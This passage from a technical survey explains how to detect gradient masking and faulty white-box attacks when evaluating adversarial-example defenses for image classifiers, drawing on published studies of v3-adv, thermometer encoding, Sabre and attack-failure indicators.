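But the comparison is more precise because both attacks used the same images. Images on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the gap. If only the transfer attack succeeded on b images and only the white-box attack succeeded on c, then b − c = 100 here, and the standard error of the gap is roughly √(b + c)/n. If the attacks disagreed on 400 images, the standard error would be 0.2 points, a fifth of the gap. If they disagreed on 3,000, it would be 0.55 points, and the gap could easily be chance.

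The published totals roughly limit how many images could have fooled the network under one attack but not the other. The network misclassified 20.2% of unaltered images, or about 2,020 in 10,000. If those stayed misclassified under both attacks, the white-box attack caused about 580 more errors and the transfer attack about 680 more, so at most 1,260 images fooled the network under only one attack. The standard error of the gap between the attacks is then at most 0.35 percentage points. The gap is at least 2.8 times that, which would normally count as a real difference.

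The 73.0% comes from the most successful of 20 transfer attacks, while the 74.0% comes from a single white-box attack, and the best of 20 results tends to look good partly by luck. A cautious correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by 20, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3. The gap would exceed that threshold only if the two attacks disagreed on fewer than about 1,100 images. The published figures don't show how many images they disagreed on, but a list of which images each attack broke would.

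This uncertainty is about how the attacks would compare on other images. On these 10,000 images, the transfer attack fooled the model on about 100 more than the white-box attack did, so the white-box attack was certainly not the strongest available. But a gap this small is poor evidence for a claim about the model's gradients.

### Single-step adversarial training

A much larger gap appeared in v3-adv, an earlier ImageNet network that Kurakin and his co-authors had trained on single-step adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that it was vulnerable to black-box attacks. Kurakin's team had concluded that it should be safe from them because it resisted single-step attacks, and the iterative examples that did fool it transferred poorly between networks.

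The training attack, Step-LL, is a variant of FGSM. It finds the class the network considers least likely, y_LL, and moves the image towards it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

Adversarial training ideally chooses weights θ that keep the loss low at the worst point in each image's ε-ball. Single-step training replaces the worst point with whatever point a single gradient step finds. Because the weights determine the gradient as well as the predicted labels, training can lower the loss at that point by weakening the attack instead of making the network robust. Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum, in which the loss is still high somewhere in the ball but the attack no longer finds that place. For example, two networks could both have a loss of 0.1 at the Step-LL point, and so count as equally good in training, even though the highest loss in the ball is 0.12 for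 one and 6 for the other.

To see whether this had happened, the researchers compared the losses reached by Step-LL and an iterative attack on 1,000 test images. Step-LL's loss was 19% of the iterative attack's for an ordinary Inception v3 network and 7% for v3-adv. Step-LL examples crafted on v3-adv were also weaker against other networks. An undefended Inception v4 network classified 68.9% of them correctly, compared with 60.8% of those crafted on the ordinary network. Inception v4 had not been trained on such examples, so v3-adv had done more than learn to recognise its training examples.

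In an earlier version of the study, the researchers raised ε to 1 on MNIST, so the signed gradient completely replaced the image. A network trained on FGSM examples still classified 43% of the resulting images correctly. In many cases, the gradient had traced the outline of the digit, so the new image still showed the correct digit.

These are the ImageNet results for v3-adv, all with ε = 16/256 and converted from error rates:

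| Attack | Robust accuracy of v3-adv |
|---|---|
| Step-LL on v3-adv itself | 73.4% |
| Step-LL transferred from Inception ResNet v2 | 64.8% |
| Step-LL transferred from Inception v3 | 64.4% |
| Step-LL transferred from adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 | 64.1% |
| Step-LL transferred from Inception v4 | 63.7% |
| Strongest of 20 transfer attacks | 59.2% |
| Two gradient steps on v3-adv itself | 41.7% |
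| One random step, then one gradient step on v3-adv itself | 35.2% |

All four Step-LL transfers beat white-box Step-LL. The largest gap, 9.7 points, is about 15 standard errors even if the samples are treated as independent, so noise cannot explain it. A difference in the number of steps cannot explain it either, because the attack was the same each time. Another network's gradient was more useful than v3-adv's own gradient for finding adversarial examples against v3-adv.

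The last row tests the explanation directly. If the loss curves sharply only very close to each image, an attacker should do better by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+Step-LL, or R+FGSM when it uses the true label:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where each entry of z is random and equally likely to be positive or negative

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, y))

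The version with y_LL subtracts the gradient step, as Step-LL does. With α = ε/2, the random step and the gradient step each get half the budget. Shortening the gradient step alone weakens the attack. In the earlier version of the study, FGSM with a budget of ε − α did worse than FGSM with the full ε on every network. Adding the random step more than made up for this, and accuracy on v3-adv fell from 73.4% to 35.2%. The random step also helped against undefended networks, though less, with accuracy on the ordinary Inception v3 falling from 30.4% to 20.0%.

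On v3-adv, a random first step even beat a first step along the gradient, which left accuracy at 41.7%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On an Inception ResNet v2 network trained with the same method, the gradient was still better than a random direction, with accuracy at 58.4% after two gradient steps and 62.5% when the first step was random. But transferred Step-LL still beat the white-box version on this network, lowering accuracy to as little as 69.0%, compared with 78.6%.

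#### A reversal belongs to a pair of attacks

v3-adv shows a clear reversal when the white-box attack is Step-LL, but none when the attack takes two gradient steps. The two-step attack lowers accuracy to 41.7%, below the 59.2% under the strongest transfer attack. Both comparisons use the same network, with the same gradient at each image. An evaluator who started with the two-step attack would not have seen a reversal, even though the gradient near each image was just as misleading.

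A transfer attack can also beat a white-box attack simply because the white-box attack is weak. If a white-box attack returns every image unchanged, the model keeps its clean accuracy, and almost any transfer attack will do better on almost any model. That result would not be evidence about the model's gradients, so a report that a transfer attack did better needs to name both attacks and their settings.

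Single-step attacks are weak, so the reversal on v3-adv could not establish masking by itself. The other evidence for masking is the drop in the loss ratio, the weak adversarial examples that v3-adv produced for attacking other networks, and the effect of the random step.

#### Removing the degenerate outcome

Tramèr and colleagues tried to fix the training with Ensemble Adversarial Training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks whose weights do not change. The network in training cannot weaken those examples. The loss ratio rose from 7% to 13% and 18% in the two Inception v3 networks they trained this way. The network at 13% still showed a reversal, with 70.0% accuracy under white-box Step-LL and 66.0% under the strongest transfer attack. The network at 18% returned to the usual order, with 56.7% under the white-box attack and 66.6% under the transfer attack.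 The two-step attack was also stronger than R+Step-LL again.

The networks now had more useful gradients, but they were not robust. Iterative white-box attacks and R+Step-LL broke them about as often as they broke v3-adv. Tramèr and colleagues add in an April 2020 note that a later transfer attack had reduced IRv2-adv-ens's accuracy to 22%, so neither the 74.0% nor the 73.0% was close to its true robustness.

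Training on R+FGSM examples instead did not help much. An MNIST network trained this way reached over 90% accuracy on new R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. Single-step training can work, however. The 2020 note cites Wong and co-authors, who tuned the step sizes, stopped training early, and obtained robustness comparable to training with iterative attacks.

### Thermometer encoding

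In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel value in a network's input with a row of bits called a thermometer code. Each bit is 1 if the value is above that bit's threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.68 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it past 0.7 switches on another bit. They wanted to make the network less linear because Goodfellow and his co-authors had blamed linearity for adversarial examples.

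Because the code changes in jumps, ordinary PGD cannot work through it. The paper proposing the defense therefore introduced its own iterative white-box attack, which searches over the codes, and used seven steps of it for adversarial training. The paper reported 79.16% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a previous best of 50.00%.

The original evaluation also included a transfer attack, which was more effective than the white-box attack. As Athalye and colleagues pointed out, examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%. The transfer attack needed only the defended network's labels, so its greater success was already a warning that the white-box attack was too weak.

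Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defended network with BPDA, using a smooth function in place of the jumps on the backward pass:

| Attack on the defended network, ε = 0.031 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The defense authors' white-box attack | 80% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained network | 67% |
| BPDA | 30% |

Each figure is an upper bound. The transfer result showed that the 80% was wrong, but it was still 37 points above the BPDA result, so it was not a good estimate of the true value.

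A reader who noticed the reversal and simply replaced 80% with 67% could have been misled, because the defense would still have seemed a large improvement on the previous best of 50%. Under BPDA it was worse than adversarial training without the encoding, which Athalye and colleagues measured at 47%. They attribute this to training against a weak attack, which did not teach the network to resist a stronger one. Without adversarial training, the encoding gave 50% accuracy under its authors' attack and 0% under BPDA.

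When a transfer attack beats a white-box attack, the gap between their scores is therefore only a lower bound on the error in the white-box score. Here the gap was 13 points, and the error was at least 50. On v3-adv, the largest gap with the same attack was 9.7 points, and the random step showed an error of at least 38.2. A small gap can accompany a large error because the transfer attack has weaknesses too. Its examples have to work on a different network from the one that produced them.

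### Comparing the attacks image by image

A transfer attack can do worse on average and still reveal a fault. Take an invented test set of 1,000 images, all of which the model classifies correctly before any attack. The white-box attack breaks 520 and the transfer attack breaks 430, so the robust accuracies are 48% and 57%. There is no reversal in these totals. But suppose that 60 of the images the transfer attack broke are ones the white-box attack missed:

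| | Transfer attack broke it | Transfer attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack broke it | 370 | 150 | 520 |
| White-box attack failed | 60 | 420 | 480 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

Together, the attacks broke 580 images, so the per-example worst-case accuracy is 42%. One in eight of the images that withstood the white-box attack was not robust.

The deduction from the start of this section applies to each image separately. A white-box attacker has a private copy of the model, so they can try both attacks on an image and submit whichever result works. The strongest white-box attack therefore succeeds on at least 580 of these images. If the transfer attack succeeds on even one image where the evaluator's white-box attack fails, the evaluator's attack was not the strongest.

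When a transfer attack breaks more images than a white-box attack, the difference is the minimum number of images that only the transfer attack broke. On v3-adv, examples from Inception v4 broke 9.7 percentage points more of the 10,000 images than white-box Step-LL did, so at least 970 images were broken only by the transfer attack. The number is higher if the white-box attack broke any images that the transfer attack did not, because each of those offsets one in the totals. With thermometer encoding, accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack and 67% under the transfer attack, so the per-example score is between 47%, if the two attacks broke entirely different images, and 67%, if the transfer attack broke every image that the white-box attack did.

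A few of these images don't justify suspecting masking. Iterative attacks start from random points and stop after a limited number of steps, so even a good one will miss some adversarial examples. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors, combining the AutoAttack attacks lowered the score by only 0.24 points, or about 24 images in 10,000. In the invented example, the transfer attack alone lowers the score by 6 points.

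Carlini and colleagues expect a gradient-free attack to succeed on very few images where a gradient-based white-box attack fails. When there are more, they recommend examining whether those images have something in common and why the white-box attack missed them. Evaluators need to have kept each attack's result on each image to do this, because averages don't show which images these are.

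## Finding out why the white-box attack failed

After a reversal, the evaluator's next step depends on why the white-box attack was weak. If PGD stopped too early, a longer run gives a more accurate score, and the defense may be sound. If the defense masks its gradients, the evaluator needs a different attack.

White-box attacks can be weak even when there is no defense. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, blame such failures on poor settings, too few steps or masked gradients. They compared PGD with their own gradient-based attack, which starts from an image the model already gets wrong and follows the decision boundary towards the original. On an undefended ImageNet network, with ε = 0.0006, accuracy was 51.0% under PGD and 37.0% under the new attack, a gap of 14 points, even though they had tuned PGD over a range of settings. On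 the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors, the two attacks were only 0.1 points apart.

### Six possible causes

| Cause | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|
| Too few iterations | The loss is still rising at the last step, and a longer run breaks more images |
| Poor step size | The loss swings up and down, or rises so slowly that the attack ends well inside the budget |
| Unsuitable loss | The loss levels off while the label is still correct, and a different loss breaks the image in the same number of steps |
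| Numerical saturation | The gradient is exactly zero and the top probability is exactly 1, but a loss computed from the logits has a usable gradient |
| Software bug | The results make no sense for a working attack, such as higher accuracy under attack than without one |
| Masking by the defense | New settings and losses don't help, but the attack works once the attacker removes or replaces part of the defense |

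These causes can overlap. Saturation is a form of gradient masking even when there is no defense. If a network learned to mask its gradients during training, it may have no separate component to remove. The best signs of masking are then that another network's gradient works better for the attack than the network's own, or that its own works better after a random step. v3-adv showed both.

### Checks from cheap to expensive

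The images on which only the transfer attack succeeded are a good place to start, because the evaluator already has an adversarial example for each. These images may share a class, or the model may be unusually confident about them. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, one small network had a zero gradient on all 500 test images of filled-in bubbles and on none of the 500 blank ones. Running the attack for too few iterations would be unlikely to split the two classes so cleanly.

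Measuring the target's loss at points along the straight line from the original image to the transferred one also helps. A steady rise suggests that gradient steps could have reached an adversarial image, so the attack's settings are the likely problem. If the loss stays flat and then jumps, as it did with the staircase classifier, the gradient at the original image gave the attack no useful direction.

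The next check is to plot the loss against iterations for the same images. If the loss is flat from the first step, the gradient is probably zero. If it falls, the attack may be moving in the wrong direction, perhaps because of a sign error. If it rises and then levels off, the attack could have found the point with the highest loss in the ball, or it could be stuck at a point with lower loss.

If the curve is still rising at the end, the evaluator should double the number of steps, and keep doubling until accuracy stops falling. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) re-evaluated an ensemble defense whose designers had tested it with 10 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell from 48% with 10 steps to 0% with 100. If doubling changes nothing, the number of steps was not the problem, but another setting might be.

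Step size needs a separate test. An attack with n steps of size α can move a pixel by at most nα, so seven steps of 1/255 from the original image can't use the full budget of ε = 8/255. If α is 2ε or more, every step moves each pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its permitted range, and the attack can't reach the values in between.

Changing the loss comes next. The usual cross-entropy loss depends on probabilities, which can saturate. Uesato and colleagues instead use the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest of the others, because logits respond more linearly to the input. AutoAttack uses a scaled version of the margin, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

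DLR = −(z_y − max{zⱼ : j ≠ y}) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Pintor's group ran the same PGD variant, APGD, with each loss:

| Defense | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector) | 3% | 68% |
| Deep Neural Rejection (a detector) | 2% | 20% |

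Neither loss is better for every model. With Deep Neural Rejection, the logits were often nearly equal, so the denominator of DLR became extremely small and the loss saturated. If accuracy under attack drops sharply after the loss is changed, the old loss was unsuitable for that model. If both losses fail, the fault is more likely to be in the search, the code or the model.

Random starts can help when the gradient is bad only at the original image. If each restart breaks a few more images, PGD is probably just missing some adversarial examples on one run that it finds on another. A large drop in accuracy after the first random step suggests that the loss curves sharply around the original images. Random starts are less useful against saturation, because the gradient can be zero at the new point too.

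Query attacks are slower, so they can wait until these checks have failed. If SPSA breaks many images that PGD missed, the loss has a useful slope over small but finite distances that the computed gradient missed. If SPSA also fails, that is only weak evidence that the defense works. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a defense called Adversarial Interpolation had 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 73.0% under SPSA, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0%. A query attack can also have the same problem as the white-box attack. If it uses probabilities that have rounded to exactly 1 and 0, small changes to the image don't change them, so it should use logits or only labels instead.

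The last check is random search, which draws thousands of points from the ε-ball and tests the model on each. If it finds adversarial examples where PGD did not, they cannot be very rare, and PGD has failed badly. If it finds none, adversarial examples may still exist in a part of the ball too small to hit by chance.

If a query attack still beats the white-box attack after the evaluator has tried other settings and losses, the most likely causes are a bug in the gradient code and gradient masking. The evaluator can tell them apart by moving the image a tiny distance and comparing the change in loss with the change the gradient predicts. If the two differ, the code is computing the wrong gradient, or someone has deliberately substituted another. If they match for tiny moves but not for larger ones, the gradient is correct but predicts the loss poorly across the rest of the ball, which is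 masking. Removing the defense's components one at a time, or applying BPDA to them, can then show which one is responsible.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues automated several of these checks. Their six indicators are:

1. **Unavailable gradients.** The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error.
2. **Unstable predictions.** The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image.
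3. **Silent success.** The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that was not adversarial.
4. **Incomplete optimization.** The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the attack's total improvement in the loss.
5. **Transfer failure.** The attack fooled the source model but not the target.
6. **Unconstrained attack failure.** The attack fails even without a budget.

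Evaluators compute the first two indicators on a small sample, typically ten images, before running the attack. If either is positive, they use BPDA or average the gradient over random draws. After the attack, they check the next three indicators, correct any fault and repeat the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails for no apparent reason, they check the sixth.

The third indicator came from a bug in the PGD code of four popular libraries, CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks, which returned the last point of the search instead of the best one. In the original evaluation of a defense that randomly transforms inputs, returning the last point discarded an adversarial example for 33% of the images. A transfer attack could beat a white-box attack with this flaw even if the gradients were good.

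The group re-evaluated seven defenses on 100 images each:

| Defense | Main faults found | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy loss, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy loss, discarded successes | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
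| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Steps too small to converge | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid | No gradient, poor source model | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | No convergence, attack trapped in the rejection class | 75% | 3% |

None of the indicators was positive for the two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The measure behind the second indicator averaged 0.41 for k-Winners-Take-All, 1.00 for random input transformations, and less than 0.04 for the other seven models, including the controls. But the group tested only two controls and chose its thresholds using the same nine models. None of the nine masked its gradients as a result of single-step training, so the results don't show whether the indicators would detect that kind of masking.

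The sixth indicator is harder to interpret. When Pintor's group tested six more published defenses with APGD, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for each defense, and the group concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports that an unconstrained attack using plain PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for three of these defenses, those of Carmon, Sehwag and Wu and their respective co-authors. The failures may therefore reflect how the unconstrained attack was set up more than they reflect the defenses.

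A clean result on all six indicators doesn't prove robustness either. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Measuring how misleading a gradient is

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* looks for a score that shows how strongly a network masks its gradients. It tests five metrics on 25 CIFAR-10 networks:

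- **FGSM-PGD cosine similarity** compares the direction of the FGSM perturbation with that of the PGD perturbation. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.
- **PGD collinearity** is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations after consecutive PGD steps. It is low if PGD keeps changing course.
- **Linearization error** is the relative error from predicting a logit at a perturbed image with the gradient at the original.
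- **Gradient norm** is the average size of the loss gradient.
- **Robustness information** compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a nearby point on the decision boundary.

The study classed six of the 22 defended networks as masked, mainly because they did far better under FGSM than under stronger attacks. The ranges below are for ε = 8/255 where the metric depends on a budget:

| Metric | 6 masked networks | 16 other defended networks | 3 undefended networks |
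|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGD cosine similarity | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.06–0.29 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Linearization error | 2.0–11.3 | 0.1–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 |
| Gradient norm | 0.02–0.74 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Robustness information | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.34–0.78 |

The first three metrics completely separate the masked networks from the other defended ones. The study recommends the two cosine metrics, which also tracked the severity of masking most closely. Some of this success is to be expected, because a network whose FGSM and PGD perturbations point in different directions is also likely to have very different accuracies under the two attacks.

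The undefended networks are a bigger problem, because two of them had cosine similarities of 0.06 and 0.07, as low as the worst masked networks, although PGD broke every test image on both. A low score means that the first gradient step poorly predicts where PGD ends up, but PGD may still find an adversarial example. The metrics are therefore most useful for comparing a defended network with one of the same architecture that is known to be robust. The study recommends such a reference because scores vary between architectures.

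### Saturated ballot classifiers

The undefended classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One of them, a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, had a zero gradient at the first PGD step for all 1,000 images in one test.

The study traces the zeros through the last layer for two similar-looking marks. For the first, the logits were 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" should have been e^(−97.8), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computed value was 0, so the gradient vanished. For the second, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, and the probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ produced a tiny but nonzero gradient. That was enough for PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign.

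DLR needs three classes and a ballot classifier has two, so the researchers kept only the numerator. The resulting loss is the wrong class's logit minus the correct one's. Its slope with respect to each logit is 1 or −1 however confident the network is. They ran APGD with this loss and with cross-entropy on two versions of the ResNet-20:

| Training data | Loss | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
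|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Includes borderline marks | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Modified DLR | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

Two of the cross-entropy results are warning signs. The first network's accuracy rose when the attacker's budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255. The second network still seemed perfect at 255/255, a budget that lets the attacker replace the image entirely. With the modified loss, accuracy never rose as the budget increased.

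The second network also shows that a broken attack can give roughly the right answer. Its gradients were useless under cross-entropy, but the repaired attack still succeeded on only 0.5% of images at 16/255. The zero gradients were not evidence that the network was fragile at that budget.

### Differentially private training

The ballot researchers mistakenly believed that all earlier examples of gradient masking involved defenses against adversarial examples. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, had found it in networks trained to protect privacy. Differentially private training limits how much a network can reveal about any one training example. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum size C and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC. These gradients are taken with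 respect to the network's weights, but the procedure can also affect the network's gradients with respect to the image.

Tursynbek and co-authors had reported that some private networks were also more robust. Boenisch and her co-authors trained the same small architecture on MNIST and saw the same pattern. With C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten iterations and never reached 100%, even at ε = 0.3. With the same privacy settings, PGD's success rate did not plateau on a second architecture, LeNet.

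The Boundary Attack, which needs only labels, gave the opposite result. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, it succeeded on 19.1% of images for the ordinary network and 98.3% for the private one with σ = 2. This was not strictly a reversal, because PGD had an ℓ∞ budget and could not alter any pixel by more than 0.3, while a change of ℓ2 size 1 can. The comparison between the two networks is still fair, because both faced the same Boundary Attack.

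The transfer tests avoided this problem by using PGD with ε = 0.3 on every source model. The networks with the plateau seemed most vulnerable to these examples too. Boenisch and colleagues then looked at gradients inside the networks. The private networks had more zero gradients than the ordinary network, and at one layer their nonzero gradients ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 in the ordinary network.

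They also chose privacy settings that would make the masking worse. On three networks with these settings, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes of size 1.34 to 1.82, compared with 1.20 on the ordinary network. This made them look more robust, but the Boundary Attack broke at least 80.7% of images on each with changes no larger than 1. A second gradient-based attack had therefore supported the wrong conclusion, so agreement between PGD and another gradient-based attack is weak evidence that either works.

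### One line of code in Sabre

In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted a paper on a defense called Sabre, which filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers reported that the best attack succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0% by changing one line of code.

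The designers had put the filter inside a BPDA wrapper, which made the attack treat the filter's slope as 1. But the filter already had a useful slope, and the wrapper replaced it with a worse estimate. When Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation on MNIST, accuracy fell below 5% at ε = 0.3, and it reached 0% when he raised the iterations from 7 to 100. The original attack had failed because of a bug in the evaluation code, not because of masking by the defense.

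The designers then released three revisions, and Carlini broke each of them:

- The second version rounded pixel values with a function whose slope was negative almost everywhere, so PGD moved away from adversarial examples. Adding a BPDA wrapper raised the attack's success rate to 100% on a CIFAR-10 model that Carlini trained himself. On MNIST, where the function rounded pixels to 0 or 1, the attack succeeded on 21% of images, compared with a published 13% for rounding alone.
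- The third rounded its inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient zero. It appeared to have 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 until Carlini left out the rounding while crafting the attack, after which accuracy was 0%.
- The fourth had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of each step and accuracy fell to 4%. He did not establish why the gradient pointed the wrong way.

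The original paper contained signs that its white-box attack was failing. Sabre had about 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn any image grey. PGD with 100 iterations was also less effective than a single FGSM step. The designers replied that a theoretical weakness at ε = 0.5 does not guarantee that an attack will find it, and that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also run attacks that don't use them.

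Carlini reports no transfer test on the first version, and the most obvious one might well have missed the bug. An evaluator would probably have crafted examples on the classifier without the filter. The faulty attack already used that classifier's gradient and ignored the filter's, so the transferred examples would have followed similar directions. They also would not have passed through the real filter while being crafted, so they could easily have failed too. A differentiable copy of the whole defense would have been a better source model, but an evaluator who attacked it correctly would already have had the gradient that the wrapper removed.

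For one dataset, of spoken commands, the published results were enough to show that the attack had failed. Sabre's accuracy was 83.57% on unaltered recordings and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. The designers attributed the increase to the filter, which removes more noise when it detects more. Even if that is correct, PGD did not find the worst case, because the unaltered recordings are always within the attacker's budget and accuracy on them was 12 points lower.

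A transfer test did expose the fault in the third version. Carlini broke that version by attacking a copy of the model without the rounding, which made the break a transfer attack. The copy had the same weights as the target and differed by a single line of code.

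## How strong the transfer attack has to be

A transfer attack can expose a faulty white-box attack only by succeeding on images where the white-box attack failed. If the transferred examples are too weak, the white-box attack will have the higher success rate even on a model with badly masked gradients, and the evaluator will miss the problem. Like a statistical test, the comparison has a power, which is the chance that the transfer attack has the higher success rate when the model does mask its gradients. This power depends heavily on how strong the transfer attack is.

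### What a weak attack misses

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with examples crafted on an ordinary ImageNet classifier at ε = 4/255. LGV, the most successful of ten transfer attacks, changed the predicted labels of 90.1% of images on an undefended ResNet-50 but only 2.9% on the adversarially trained one. AutoAttack changed 43.8% on the adversarially trained network.

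Suppose a defender adds a component that spoils this network's gradients, so that white-box attacks change only a tenth as many labels. They would still change 4.4% of the labels, more than LGV did. The evaluator would not see the transfer attack outperform the white-box attack, even though the white-box attack had missed nine in ten of the labels it should have changed.

If a transfer attack is weak, the absence of a reversal can be little evidence that a defense is not masked. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 new defenses were masked. A strong transfer attack produced a reversal on 24 masked defenses and 7 others, so 6 of the remaining 69 (9%) were masked. If a weak attack produces a reversal on only 6 masked defenses and 2 others, 24 of the remaining 92 (26%) are masked, which is close to the 30% the evaluator would have guessed before running any attack.

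Comparing the attacks image by image makes the test somewhat more sensitive. LGV's 2.9% comes to about 146 of the 5,000 test images. If half of those withstood the white-box attack, the evaluator would have 73 images to investigate, even though LGV broke fewer images overall. But the gain could be small, because the images that break most easily under transfer may also break under a poor white-box attack.

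### One model, two verdicts

The transfer attacks of 2017 did little damage to the ImageNet network IRv2-adv-ens. Tramèr and colleagues measured a loss of 7.4 points from the accuracy of an undefended network of the same architecture on unaltered images. By April 2020, an attack by Wu and co-authors had cut the accuracy of IRv2-adv-ens to 22% with a budget of ε = 16/255, almost exactly the same as in 2017. Transfer attacks had therefore gone from lowering the same network's accuracy by 1 point more than white-box Step-LL to lowering it by 52 points more.

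On one of the Inception v3 networks with ensemble adversarial training, white-box Step-LL beat the best transfer attack by about 10 points in 2017, but a transfer attack from 2020 reversed the order. The 2020 attack reduced every network in the study to at most 22% accuracy, at least 34 points below this network's accuracy under white-box Step-LL. In other tests, this network's gradients had looked about as useful as an ordinary network's, so the reversal probably has more to do with the weakness of a single-step attack than with gradient masking.

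The newer attacks mostly changed how the attacker computes each step on the source. Some randomly alter the image before taking the gradient, and Wu's attack relies more on the gradient that flows through a network's skip connections, which carry values past some of its layers. MI-FGSM adds momentum:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attacker moves each pixel by the sign of gₜ₊₁, which combines the current gradient with those from earlier steps. Directions that recur across steps add up, while those that change tend to cancel.

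In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes matter when the source model stays the same. They crafted every example on one undefended ResNet-50, using 1,000 images and ε = 16/255. In the table below, I-FGSM is essentially PGD without a random start. VMI-FGSM adjusts each gradient using the average gradient at nearby points, and GRA is a more recent gradient-based attack. HGD and DiffPure are defenses that clean an image before classifying it.

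| Attack | The source itself | Adversarially trained network | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.8% | 60.0% | 91.2% | 84.2% |
| I-FGSM | 0.4% | 60.3% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.1% | 59.4% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 0.4% | 58.1% | 52.5% | 77.1% |
| GRA | 2.5% | 50.3% | 26.4% | 58.7% |

An evaluator using only I-FGSM would measure HGD's robust accuracy at 94.1%, while one using GRA would measure 26.4%. GRA was the least successful of the four iterative attacks on the source model but the most successful on every defense, so success on the source model did not predict this difference.

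A defense can have high average accuracy over many attacks and still do badly against some of them. A 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, scored each defense by its average accuracy over all the submitted attacks. The winner averaged 95.3%, but Tramèr and colleagues report that its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some of those attacks.

### Why confident examples transfer better

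Two linear classifiers with two classes are enough to show why. Let m_s be the correct class's lead over the wrong one on the source, and m_t its lead on the target. Suppose the two classifiers' gradients have the same length and differ in direction by an angle θ. The attacker follows the source's gradient until the wrong class leads by κ, which lowers the source's margin by m_s + κ. The target's margin falls by that amount times cos θ, so the target makes a mistake when

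(m_s + κ) · cos θ > m_t

If both margins start at 10 and cos θ is 0.5, an example that only just crosses the source's boundary lowers the target's margin to 5, so the target still classifies it correctly. To fool the target, the attacker needs κ above 10. If cos θ is 0.25, κ has to exceed 30. If the gradients are at right angles, raising κ doesn't help.

Higher confidence also requires a larger perturbation. Its size is proportional to m_s + κ, so κ = 10 doubles it and κ = 30 quadruples it. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change is therefore a poor choice for a transfer test. An attacker who stops as soon as the source makes a mistake also leaves the rest of the budget unused. Carlini and Wagner's results on MNIST fit this account, since their examples needed a higher κ to transfer to a distilled network than to another ordinary one.

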